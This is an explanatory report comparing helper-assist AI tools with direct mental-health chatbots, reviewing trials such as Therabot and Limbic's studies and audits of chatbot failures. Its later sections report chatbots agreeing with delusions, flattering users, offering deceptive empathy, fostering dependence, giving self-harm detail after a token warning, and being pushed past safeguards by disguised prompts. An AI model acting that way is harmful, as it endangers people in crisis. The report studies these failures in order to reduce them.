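# AI tools for mental-health helpers and chatbots that speak to users directly: how to design each safely

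## The two arrangements and the people in them

Large language models are used in mental-health support in two ways. A large language model (a model, for short) is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies to the text it receives. A direct chatbot is a model that sends messages straight to the user, the person seeking help, without a person approving each one. The user may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or another crisis. A helper tool is a model whose output goes to a helper, who talks to the user and decides what reaches them. The helper is a volunteer, peer supporter, lay health worker or novice counsellor without a clinical licence. Both arrangements can use the same model, and much of the difference in safety depends on whether the user or a helper reads its output first.

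### One message through both arrangements

In an invented case, a 24-year-old woman types at one in the morning: "I haven't slept for three nights and my sister won't pick up. Nobody would notice if I wasn't here." The last sentence may express loneliness or suicidal thinking, and a good responder has to find out which.

On a text helpline with a helper tool, her message waits until a volunteer is free to read it. The software also sends it to the model, and a suggested reply appears beside the volunteer's chat window. Suppose the suggestion is that things will look better after some rest, which doesn't address her last sentence. The volunteer can delete it and ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide. If she says yes, the volunteer begins a handover, which means passing a user at risk to someone able to act, such as a supervisor, a clinician or an emergency service. In that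 case, the poor suggestion has delayed the volunteer by a few seconds. It does the user much more harm if the volunteer is tired, has three other chats open and sends it.

If she had typed the same words into a direct chatbot, she would have received a reply within seconds, and no one else would have read it first. The operator may have set policy controls, which are rules, enforced by software or procedure, on what the model may say, to whom and when. A rule triggered by her last sentence could hold back the poor reply or add a helpline number. If no rule is triggered, the user, who has not slept for three nights, is the only person who can object to the reply.

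### Why nobody can read a model's replies in advance

Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* that these programs are trained to predict words in sequences, using an enormous collection of text. Developers then fit the model to a task, either with written instructions and examples (prompting) or with further training on a smaller, selected set of texts (fine-tuning).

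Older mental-health chatbots such as Woebot and Tessa used fixed rules or decision trees to choose among messages that people had written in advance. They often struggled with users' answers that their designers had not foreseen, which probably contributed to their high dropout rates. A language model handles unforeseen answers better, but a clinical team cannot read every sentence it might send, as it can with a scripted chatbot.

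Stade and colleagues also suspect that the training text contains few psychotherapy transcripts. A model can phrase an alternative belief in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to test and revise unhelpful thoughts. But they were unsure whether it could keep up the turn-by-turn questioning that changes what someone believes. They wrote in early 2024 and models have improved a great deal since, though better prose alone would not show that this questioning works on the user.

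### Helpers, and why services depend on them

Helpline volunteers answer calls and texts from strangers, usually in shifts. Online peer supporters, many of whom have had similar problems themselves, write to users on forums and chat platforms. Lay health workers often belong to task-sharing programmes, in which trained and supervised non-specialists provide defined parts of mental-health care. Training typically takes days or weeks, and only hours on some peer platforms, compared with years for a clinical licence. Many new helpers therefore know how to listen and when to call a supervisor, but have had little practice with rare, dangerous conversations.

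Services rely on helpers because there are far too few clinicians. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) cites an average of one mental-health professional per 100,000 people in low-income regions, against 60 in high-income countries. Richer countries also fall short. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that half of US adults who need mental-health services receive no treatment. It also describes the people who answer in a crisis as often overworked volunteers, so helpers are scarce as well. A helper tool can ease that scarcity by making each helper better or by letting each helper handle more conversations. These aims conflict when a service uses all the time saved for extra conversations and leaves none for checking what the model wrote.

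### Steps between the two poles

A service can choose something between a volunteer working unaided and a chatbot working alone. The table below lists the options by how much the model does, from least to most, and the last column shows who has the final say over the words the user reads.

| Step | What the model does | Who holds the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and feedback before the conversation | Plays a distressed client or comments on a trainee's replies | The helper or trainer; no user is present |
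| Look-up and summaries around the conversation | Finds a local service, condenses a long chat, prepares notes | The helper, who chooses what to rely on |
| Hints | Offers a phrase, question or warning | The helper, who writes the message |
| Drafts | Writes a complete message | The helper, who sends, edits or discards it |
| Supervised chatbot | Talks to the user while a clinician reviews the conversation | Nobody, for a single message; the clinician, for whether the chatbot continues |
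| Chatbot alone | Talks to the user | No person at the time; the operator decided beforehand, through policy controls |

Practice is the safest place to begin, since a model's mistakes there don't reach users directly, though helpers might carry bad habits into real conversations. Sim and Choo (2025), in *Envisioning an AI-Enhanced Mental Health Ecosystem*, built a simulated distressed client for peer support. They found it useful for training and in some ways realistic, but it needed more variety to prepare people for real conversations. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Could AI Tools Actually Help Us Feel Better?*, one of Stade's co-authors describes a similar project in which therapists practise written exposure therapy, a five-session treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, on simulated patients while an artificial supervisor comments. Therapists have been "loving the early versions", but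 this is a developer's impression, not a measure of the therapists' skill.

Writing summaries is mostly clerical work, but a summary of the one o'clock conversation that left out "if I wasn't here" would mislead the supervisor who received the handover.

The line between hints and drafts is less clear than it looks in the table. Stade and colleagues give the example of a peer counsellor who has typed "You'll be fine". The model generates a comment that the reply could acknowledge the client's feelings, a sentence that does so, and a prompt asking whether the counsellor wants to rewrite. This starts as a hint and ends close to a draft. Sim and Choo also showed suggestions to the participants who practised with their simulated client. Some did not use them, and some said suggestions should advise rather than direct. Complete drafts save the most typing but carry the greatest risk of automation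 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Over months they may also lead to deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through reliance on a tool.

A clinician supervising a chatbot can take over, apologise or telephone the user, but only after the user has read the chatbot's message. The protection this gives depends on how soon the clinician checks the conversation. A review the next morning would not have helped the woman at one o'clock.

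### The staged proposal and the READI criteria

Stade and colleagues sort these possibilities into three stages, by analogy with driverless cars, and illustrate them with cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. At the assistive stage, the model chats with a patient to collect last week's sleep diary, much as a car warns a driver who drifts out of lane. At the collaborative stage, it writes an overview of the diary, an explanation of the treatment and a proposed sleep schedule, and the therapist corrects these before discussing them with the patient. At the fully autonomous stage, the model delivers the whole course of therapy.

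Each stage has its own drawbacks. Assistive systems give the therapist one more thing to supervise. Drafts from collaborative systems may save little time if they need heavy correction, and busy therapists may stop checking them, especially if managers raise caseloads because of the tool. An autonomous system may miss a suicide risk or give harmful care.

The stages measure how much of the treatment the model handles and how closely a professional oversees it, but not who reads its words first. The sleep-diary model is "assistive" but speaks to the patient directly. The collaborative stage covers both messages that a therapist approves before sending and a chatbot that a provider watches and can interrupt. These are very different for someone designing a crisis service, so a label such as "human in the loop" means little until the designer specifies when the human reads the message.

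INSEAD Knowledge states the rule for moving between stages most plainly: a system should not advance until it has proved "completely safe in the prior stage". This is reasonable, since nobody would let a car drive itself if it could not stay in lane, but the rule has two problems. First, when a helper reviews a model's drafts, the safety of the result is partly due to the helper. A good record at the drafting stage therefore supports a move to autonomy only if the service logged what the model wrote before the helper corrected it. Second, no human service is completely safe. The 2024 paper itself proposes a more workable standard that grades errors by seriousness: missing a mention of suicidality is unacceptable, while getting the name of a patient's partner wrong is tolerable.

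To judge whether a system is ready, Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in the policy brief *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy*, set out six criteria under the name READI, short for readiness for AI deployment and implementation:

- Safety: the application prevents dangerous behaviour and shows no inflammatory or extreme traits of its own.
- Privacy and confidentiality: it discloses no health information without the patient's authorisation and lets people see their own records.
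- Equity: it communicates without bias, works equally well for all demographic groups and responds to their cultures.
- Engagement: it holds the user's attention neither too much nor too little for that person's needs.
- Effectiveness: it reduces symptoms and impairment and improves well-being.
- Implementation: it fits clinical practice and existing technology at a reasonable cost.

The brief describes a hypothetical depression chatbot that does well on safety and privacy because it detects suicidality and protects health data. It still falls short because nobody has shown that it works better than no treatment, and its high daily use suggests that people may rely on it too heavily. A company that measured success by daily use would have seen the same figure as a good sign. READI's definitions list what to examine but set no pass marks, so a commissioner still has to decide how many missed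 risks are too many. The brief also calls for evaluation to continue after launch, since the technology and its setting can change quickly.

### People who already confide in chatbots

The staged proposal assumes that someone decides when a system may move to the next stage. Millions of people already use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental-health support without waiting for that decision. These chatbots talk to users directly, but nobody built them for this purpose.

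Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30 in the same survey, the share was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Other surveys find higher shares, partly because their questions and samples differ. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help, as had almost half of the users in severe psychological distress. That study included only people who already used such tools, and about half of US adults don't use chatbots.

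Use is growing fast among young people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, from November 2025. It found that 19.2%, or an estimated 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. Of those who used chatbots this way, 63% had told no one, and 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND notes that chatbots' tendency to flatter people may partly explain the high rating.

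A later survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 found that 34% had sought mental-health support from a chatbot at least once and 27% had done so within the past month. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) also reports that the recent users were 2.2 times as likely as others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. These users were also more likely to have talked to friends and family, but no more likely to have seen a professional. This kind of survey cannot show whether low mood leads people to chatbots or chatbots make it worse.

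Most of this use is far from a crisis, but some involves serious risk. Ajmani and colleagues cite an October 2025 OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people.

Ajmani and colleagues also asked people why they had turned to a chatbot in a crisis. In May and June 2025 they recruited 53 US adults through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit organisation, and collected written accounts of one memorable occasion. About a third (32%) said they had no access to a professional or a peer at the time, including some whose regular therapist was unavailable at that hour. A third (33%) feared judgement, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. Often the person they would normally have called was the source of the trouble,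 as with one respondent whose only support was her boyfriend.

Afterwards, 60% took a step the researchers count as constructive: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. One respondent found the repeated advice to call frustrating.

These 53 people do not represent everyone in crisis. The survey included only people who had used AI, 79% of whom were satisfied with the exchange, and only four described active suicidal thinking. It excluded anyone under 18 and relied on respondents' memories rather than transcripts. Five of the ten authors work at Microsoft, which has its own chatbot. Many respondents used AI even though they rated friends and family as available. In Purohit and Heuer's interviews with 20 people in the UK who live with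 mental-health conditions, participants considered chatbots adequate for mild or moderate distress but inadequate for crises or trauma, though people may not keep to that distinction late at night.

Even with those limits, the survey suggests that designers should compare a service with the help its users would otherwise get. Many of these respondents could not reach a trained person, or were not willing to approach one. When a helper service is closed or has a long queue, its users often have only a general chatbot or nobody to turn to.

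### What a helper adds, and what a helper costs

A helper can notice that a reply misses the point, ask an awkward question and be held accountable for the result. But helpers are expensive, users may have to wait for one, and a service can take only so many users at once. *AI and Mental Health Care*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, includes several views on this trade-off. Nicholas Jacobson, who had people monitor the therapy chatbot Therabot in his own trial, holds that no generative AI is ready to work unsupervised in mental-health care, and says the main drawback of oversight is the resources it takes. Arthur Kleinman would always keep a human in the loop. Hank Greely would drop the requirement wherever good evidence showed that the machine did as well alone, with the burden of proof on its promoters. Robert Levenson asks for a comparison of how often terrible outcomes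 follow under each arrangement, since people also tire and lose concentration.

Either arrangement can be safer in Levenson's comparison, because a helper can catch the model's errors but also make new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 in every 100 of a model's replies would do harm. A direct chatbot sends all 4. A helper who catches three quarters of them lets 1 through, and if the helper's own wording makes another 2 replies harmful, users receive 3 harmful messages in 100. If automation bias cuts the catch rate to one quarter, 3 get through and the helper's own mistakes bring the total to 5, which is more than the direct chatbot sends. Neither total includes users who give up waiting for a helper and turn to a chatbot.

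## Judging what chatbots achieve when they speak to users directly

Randomised trials have found that depression can improve more with a chatbot than without one. Few trials compare a chatbot with any other kind of help, and the main trials of generative chatbots (those built on language models) lasted eight weeks or less. In MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health calls the evidence on effectiveness "still thin".

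### How to read a chatbot trial

A trial's result applies to people like those who took part, so a commissioner should read the list of exclusions before the result. Researchers often exclude people in acute danger. This protects them, but it also means a helpline open to everyone can't assume its callers would do as well as the participants did.

The comparison group matters just as much. People tend to join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel somewhat better a month later without treatment. Comparison with a waiting list shows how much of the improvement happens anyway, but not whether the chatbot did more than a workbook or a weekly phone call would have. People given the chatbot may also improve partly because they expect to, while people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing.

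Trials that follow users only briefly can miss later relapse. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide for clinicians, cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) in which the benefits had not substantially persisted at three months.

Finally, staff may have read the conversations and stepped in during the trial. If so, the trial tested the chatbot and its staff together, and an operator who buys only the chatbot may not get the same results. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, similarly judges a device's benefits and risks partly by how involved clinicians are and whether the device is used alone or supplements other care, according to a summary of one of its advisory meetings.

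### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College fine-tuned on dialogues selected for their basis in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Heinz, Mackin and colleagues reported a randomised trial of it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a brief from Dartmouth's own Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. All had clinically significant symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one.

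Chance assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the Therabot group received daily prompts to write to the chatbot, and for another four weeks they could use it without prompts. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the trial, gives these results:

| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
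|---|---|---|
| Change in depression score, Therabot | −6.13 points | −7.93 points |
| Change in depression score, waiting list | −2.63 points | −4.22 points |
| Advantage of Therabot on anxiety, in standard deviations | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Advantage of Therabot on weight concerns, in standard deviations | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

The depression score comes from the PHQ-9, a nine-question form scored from 0 to 27. A fall of five points is a meaningful change for a patient. The other two rows give Cohen's d, the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They are wide, so the true effect on weight concerns at eight weeks could be large or close to zero.

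Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions within the Therabot group of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating-disorder concerns. But by week eight, people on the waiting list had also improved, by more than half as many points on the depression score. The difference between the groups, about 3.7 points, is a better estimate of what Therabot added. That is still a useful improvement from a tool people can open at any hour.

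Ninety-five percent of the people offered Therabot used it, sending an average of 260 messages over roughly six hours in total. They rated their working relationship with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Only seven of the trial's 210 participants dropped out.

The sample was narrower than the range of diagnoses suggests. Around 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapy trial are presumably open to the idea. About 27% were already in treatment, which may explain some of the improvement, although a similar share of the waiting-list group should also have been in treatment. Participants knew which group they were in. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* adds that the eating-disorder group was at raised risk but had no established disorder, which makes the finding much more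 relevant to prevention than to treatment. Neither the Dartmouth brief nor the National Elf Service lists the trial's exclusion criteria, so a commissioner should check them in the trial paper before applying the results to anyone acutely ill.

### What the staff did in the Therabot trial

Trained staff read every Therabot reply after it was sent and contacted the participant to correct any that were inappropriate. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot's replies, such as when it gave medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users. CrisisTalk reports that Therabot's designers also gave it three internal guardrails for high-risk chats.

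These 28 contacts probably explain little of the average fall in depression scores, because at least 78 of the 106 users had none. But nobody knows how the 15 safety episodes would have ended if no one had been reading the conversations, or whether users would have acted on the 13 bad replies. For an operator who runs a similar chatbot without staff, the trial therefore provides evidence that such conversations help people, but very little evidence that they are safe.

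Copying the staffing would be expensive. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions every eight weeks, and staff would have to find the messages that called for them among tens of millions. Heinz agrees with his co-author Jacobson that no generative chatbot is ready to work unsupervised, and says in Digital Health Insights that this includes Therabot.

### Chatbots against workbooks, scripts and ChatGPT

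Comparing a chatbot with a workbook is a harder test than comparing it with a waiting list. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave 540 adults either a generative CBT app or a digital workbook for six weeks. Limbic, a London company, makes the app, and its chief executive co-wrote the paper. The app increased engagement, as the paper's title indicates. In *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, Limbic describes the app as "as safe and effective as digital workbooks", so the company does not claim that it improves symptoms more than a workbook does.

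This is the most sobering of the 2026 trials for a commissioner. A workbook is cheap, and a clinician can read all of it in advance. Extra engagement is worth paying for if it leads to better health later, but six weeks was too short to tell whether it does.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, divided 185 adults among a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and a group that only completed assessments. Over three weeks, both chatbots reduced depressive symptoms relative to the assessment group. This was a feasibility trial, too small to rank the two chatbots reliably. But because ChatGPT also did better than no treatment, a company can't show that its therapeutic design works only by showing that its chatbot does better than no treatment.

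Generative chatbots can also be compared with the scripted chatbots of the previous generation. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues tested two versions of Woebot, one with generative features and one that followed fixed rules. The 160 US adults in the trial did not know which version they had. After two weeks, most user measures were similar in both groups, and there were no serious adverse events. All the authors worked for Woebot's maker, which had little commercial reason to want similar results.

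Pooled results are weaker than Therabot's. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found a small-to-moderate reduction in depression (0.40 standard deviations). For anxiety, it combined eight studies with 1,161 participants and found practically no effect (0.03 standard deviations, with the upper end of the confidence interval at about 0.14). The paper covers "AI-based" chatbots, a broader category than "generative" ones, so its results are not about language models alone. Still, they are a reason to wait for a second trial before counting on the large anxiety benefit in the Therabot results.

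In the systematic review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (August 2026), Leung, Johnson and colleagues found 66 studies of the general models that people already use. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 tested models on existing records, and only seven were prospective, meaning that researchers collected new data or had people interact with the model live. Ten of the 66 concerned support for treatment.

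In the review's pooled screening results, GPT-4 correctly flagged 83% of people with conditions such as depression, anxiety or suicidality, but the next study's result could be expected to fall anywhere from 2% to 100%, so this evidence is very unsettled. Leung and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support routine unsupervised use, particularly for crisis response or therapeutic conversation. They left out fine-tuned and specialised systems, so their conclusion does not cover Therabot or Limbic's products. Many of the models they reviewed are also now several generations old.

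### Limbic's comparison with human therapists

Limbic has also compared its software with licensed therapists. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues published the comparison in *Nature Medicine* as *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (2026). The figures here come from the company's summary of that paper and from *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms bring medical software to market.

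The "cognitive layer" is a set of smaller programs around a general model such as GPT-4 or Claude. They check each message for signs of risk and refer users at risk to a person. Otherwise, they estimate the user's state of mind, choose a CBT technique and write narrow instructions for the model. They check the model's reply before the user receives it.

The study enrolled 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood, worry or low self-confidence, none of whom reported being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one live session with a licensed CBT therapist, a general model alone or the same model inside the layer. Twenty-two CBT-trained clinicians then scored anonymous transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, an established measure of therapist competence.

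Models with the layer scored 4.5 on average, compared with 3.2 for models alone. About three quarters of the AI sessions with the layer passed a mark that only the top tenth of therapists' sessions reached. The result held for all four general models in the study, which suggests that much of the quality comes from the surrounding software.

Blinding the raters strengthens this design, and the human comparison was demanding. Innolitics cautions that the scale measures the quality of the session as it appears in a transcript, not whether the patient gets better, and that one session with a volunteer is not a course of treatment. The scale may also favour the layer, which chooses its techniques with a decision tree based on the CBT manual. Clinicians rated the AI above the therapists from the transcripts, but the volunteers' own ratings of the two were statistically indistinguishable.

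Limbic makes a stronger claim based on live use of its app. Its press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, reports a recovery rate of 51.7% among users with the most exposure to the layer, compared with 32.8% among those with less. The wider analysis covered 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users. These users were not randomly assigned to high or low exposure. People who are recovering may have more energy for structured exercises, and some of the users were NHS patients also seeing a human therapist. The figures are compatible with a benefit, but the workbook trial is better evidence on symptoms, and in that trial the app and the workbook performed about equally.

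### Unpacked and the supervised chatbot

On 27 August 2026 Limbic began rolling out Unpacked, a telephone therapy service for people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older adults. It entered the market through TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets selected devices be used while their makers gather evidence. The service offers patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety scheduled 20-minute CBT sessions with an AI voice agent. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* notes that patients need only a landline, so people without a smartphone or reliable internet can use the service.

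Licensed clinicians are responsible for every patient. They review progress and the content of sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can adjust the treatment or take it over. If a patient is at immediate risk, the clinician handles the handover. According to Innolitics, the service excludes anyone with suicidal ideation, a psychotic disorder, dementia or an eating disorder, and patients over 80 with signs of frailty.

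This supervised chatbot is a sensible middle course for people who would otherwise face a long wait. Limbic doesn't say in its announcement how soon after a session a clinician reviews it, or how many patients each clinician supervises. Chief executive Ross Harper told Fierce Healthcare that the approach lets the company "massively increase" the number of patients it can support. It can do so only if clinicians spend less time on each patient, even counting the time they take to review sessions.

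Alerts can make up for some of this if the software raises them when it should. Innolitics reports that the risk detector in the *Nature Medicine* study scored 0.69 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of risky messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector with that score could be missing many risky messages, raising many false alarms, or both. Limbic may have improved the detector since, so a commissioner should ask for the current rate of missed risks.

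*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a smaller pilot, without a comparison group, in which 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found none that required them to contact the user. Two hours would be a long time for someone in immediate danger. The paper gives no count of risky conversations that triggered no alert. Staff can find those only by reading some of the conversations without alerts.

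Unpacked is about six weeks old, too new to have shown results of its own. Limbic says it supports more than 820,000 patients, but that total includes people who used its software at intake or triage, so it doesn't measure experience with AI-led therapy.

Limbic's *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, a sales page for doctors' groups, explains that Medicare pays only when patients measurably improve on standard depression and anxiety questionnaires. That is a better incentive than payment per call. But depression scores fell by more than four points even among people on the Therabot waiting list, who had no chatbot. Unless someone compares Unpacked's patients with similar people outside the service, the improvement it reports will include some that would have happened anyway.

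### The missing comparison with a helper

None of these trials compares a direct chatbot with a volunteer, peer supporter or lay counsellor, working alone or with a helper tool. For someone choosing between the two arrangements, this is the most important gap in the evidence. According to the clinical guide, many trials compared chatbots with a waiting list, information or psychoeducation (teaching people about their condition).

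The closest substitute is a written test. Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, gave six models and eight German trainee psychotherapists the same ten fictional cases. Two experts, who did not know which answers came from people, rated the models higher on empathy (4.33 versus 3.14 out of 5). The trainees then attended a five-hour workshop and had five weeks with the course materials, while the models received the same materials as text. Afterwards, the gap across all the rated skills shrank from about 1.0 point to 0.6.

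The test included only eight trainees, and its models date from spring 2024. Trainee psychotherapists also have far more preparation than most helpline volunteers. The test measured single written replies, which strongly favors a model. A volunteer's value may lie in noticing a long silence or persuading a frightened person to stay on the line, and questionnaires don't capture that. A fair trial would randomly assign users to a chatbot, a helper alone or a helper with a tool, and would count those who gave up waiting as well as those who got through.

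### What the trials support

The trials justify offering direct chatbots to some adults for a limited time and with people watching. They justify much less for other groups:

| Users | What the evidence supports | Supervision it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with low mood, worry or mild symptoms and no acute risk | Self-help alongside other support, with a workbook as a serious alternative | A person who reviews alerts and can contact the user |
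| Adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety | A course of several weeks where the alternative is waiting; lasting benefit unproven | Staff who review conversations throughout and can take over |
| Adults at high risk of an eating disorder | Cautious use for prevention, on the strength of one trial | The same |
| People with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or severe substance use | No use as a substitute for care | A clinician leads the care |
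| People under 18 | Nothing from these treatment trials, which enrolled adults | Not established |

The second row is a judgement based mainly on Therabot, and it would change if a longer trial against an active treatment found no difference. None of the rows supports an unmonitored chatbot for people with clinical-level symptoms, although many such people already use one.

The row a user belongs in can change after the initial screening. Someone who joins with mild depression can become suicidal in the third week, and Therabot's staff had to deal with suicidal thoughts in a trial of only 106 users. A service that accepts only low-risk users therefore still needs a person on duty who can respond when a user's risk rises. Trials of this size are far too small to measure rare harms.

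## Finding how direct chatbots fail

Moore, Grabb and colleagues point out in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) that the Therabot trial screened out anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Most evidence about failures comes instead from researchers who send chatbots difficult messages, practitioners who read sessions closely, and lawsuits.

Moore and colleagues wrote ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions or compulsions. They sent the messages to GPT-4o, four Llama models from Meta and five publicly available therapy chatbots, and judged the replies against clinical guidelines. The general-purpose models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, even with instructions that summarised good therapeutic practice. The therapy chatbots did so about half the time,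 though ten replies from each are too few to rank them.

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports on an 18-month study with seven peer counsellors from an online support platform. The counsellors wrote CBT instructions for several GPT, Llama and Claude models and tried them on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to clients' messages from real peer-counselling transcripts. The practitioners identified 15 kinds of ethical violation in five groups: poor grasp of the client's context, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and weak handling of safety and crises. The study was qualitative and did not measure how often these violations occur.

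In the largest of these tests, *Between Help and Harm* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sent 2,046 messages from public mental-health datasets to five models, three times each. One of the five, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

### A working list of failures

An auditor can use the failures in the table below as a checklist when reading a chatbot's conversations. The evidence is good for some of them and limited for others.

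| Failure | How it arises | Visible sign | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed indirect sign of risk | The model answers the literal question | A factual answer to a worrying question, with no question in return | Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found it in all five models |
| Harmful information | Training to be helpful outweighs training to refuse | A short caution, then usable detail | The same audit, with large differences between models |
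| Agreement with delusions or hopelessness | People tend to rate agreement highly, and developers train on such ratings | The reply repeats a false belief as if it were true | Moore and colleagues found GPT-4o appropriate only about 45% of the time on delusions |
| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | Earlier messages come to outweigh the operator's instructions | Replies that the chatbot would not have given on the first day | Mostly allegations in lawsuits |
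| Stigma | The training text contains common prejudices | Warier replies once the user names a diagnosis | Survey-style questions from Moore and colleagues |
| Emotional dependence | The chatbot is always available and claims to care | Longer sessions and fewer mentions of other people | Practitioners' concerns in Iftikhar and colleagues |
| No one to hand over to | The operator has no staff on duty | A refusal, or the same helpline number again and again | Sessions in the same study |
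| Changed behaviour after an update | A supplier changes the model or its rules while the app looks the same | The same test message draws a different kind of reply | Indirect: differences between one company's models |

### Indirect signs and harmful information

People in danger don't always say so. Some ask a factual question, and a trained listener would want to know why they are asking. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models they tested handled such questions poorly. The models often gave a neutral, accurate answer and made little attempt to assess the risk.

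The models could often recognise the danger when the researchers asked them to classify a message. In one example, gpt-4o-mini labelled a message as self-harm, but when it replied to the same message it treated it as a general medical question. A service can therefore have a good risk detector and still send a bad reply, if nothing connects the two. (How to tune such a detector is a matter for "Detecting suicide risk and passing it to a person".)

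Most replies in the audit were good. Average scores ran from 4.55 for gpt-4o-mini to 4.94 for gpt-5-nano, a later OpenAI model. But about 60% of the messages involved no crisis, which makes the overall figures look better than the figures for people at risk:

| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.26% | No more than 1.2% |
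| gpt-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| deepseek-v3.2-exp | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| llama-4-scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

These percentages count only replies with the lowest possible score. The worst replies from grok-4-fast and llama-4-scout tended to open with a brief warning and then give detailed instructions. A reviewer who reads only the first line, or software that only checks for a warning, would pass these replies.

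Newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, released in August 2025, did much better than gpt-4o-mini, released 13 months earlier. Only 0.35% of gpt-5-nano's replies to messages about suicidal thoughts were harmful. But grok-4-fast came out a month after gpt-5-nano and had the worst results of all, with 6.4% harmful replies to the same messages. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than its release date. The audit included none of the leading models of 2026, so a commissioner can't assume they do as well as gpt-5-nano.

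The scoring is also imperfect. On a sample of replies, gpt-4o-mini scored within one point of the human raters 84% of the time, while the two humans scored within one point of each other 95% of the time. The model also scored its own replies, but it gave them the lowest average of the five, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself.

In February 2026 Slingshot, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash, published its own test of Ash against ChatGPT 5, 5.1 and 5.2. MindSite News reports that all of them did well on direct questions about suicide. On subtler prompts about suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, taken from a campaign group's benchmarks, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful responses 42% of the time and Ash 6%. When testers disguised their purpose to get around the safeguards, Ash's rate rose to 12%, and the general-purpose models did far worse.

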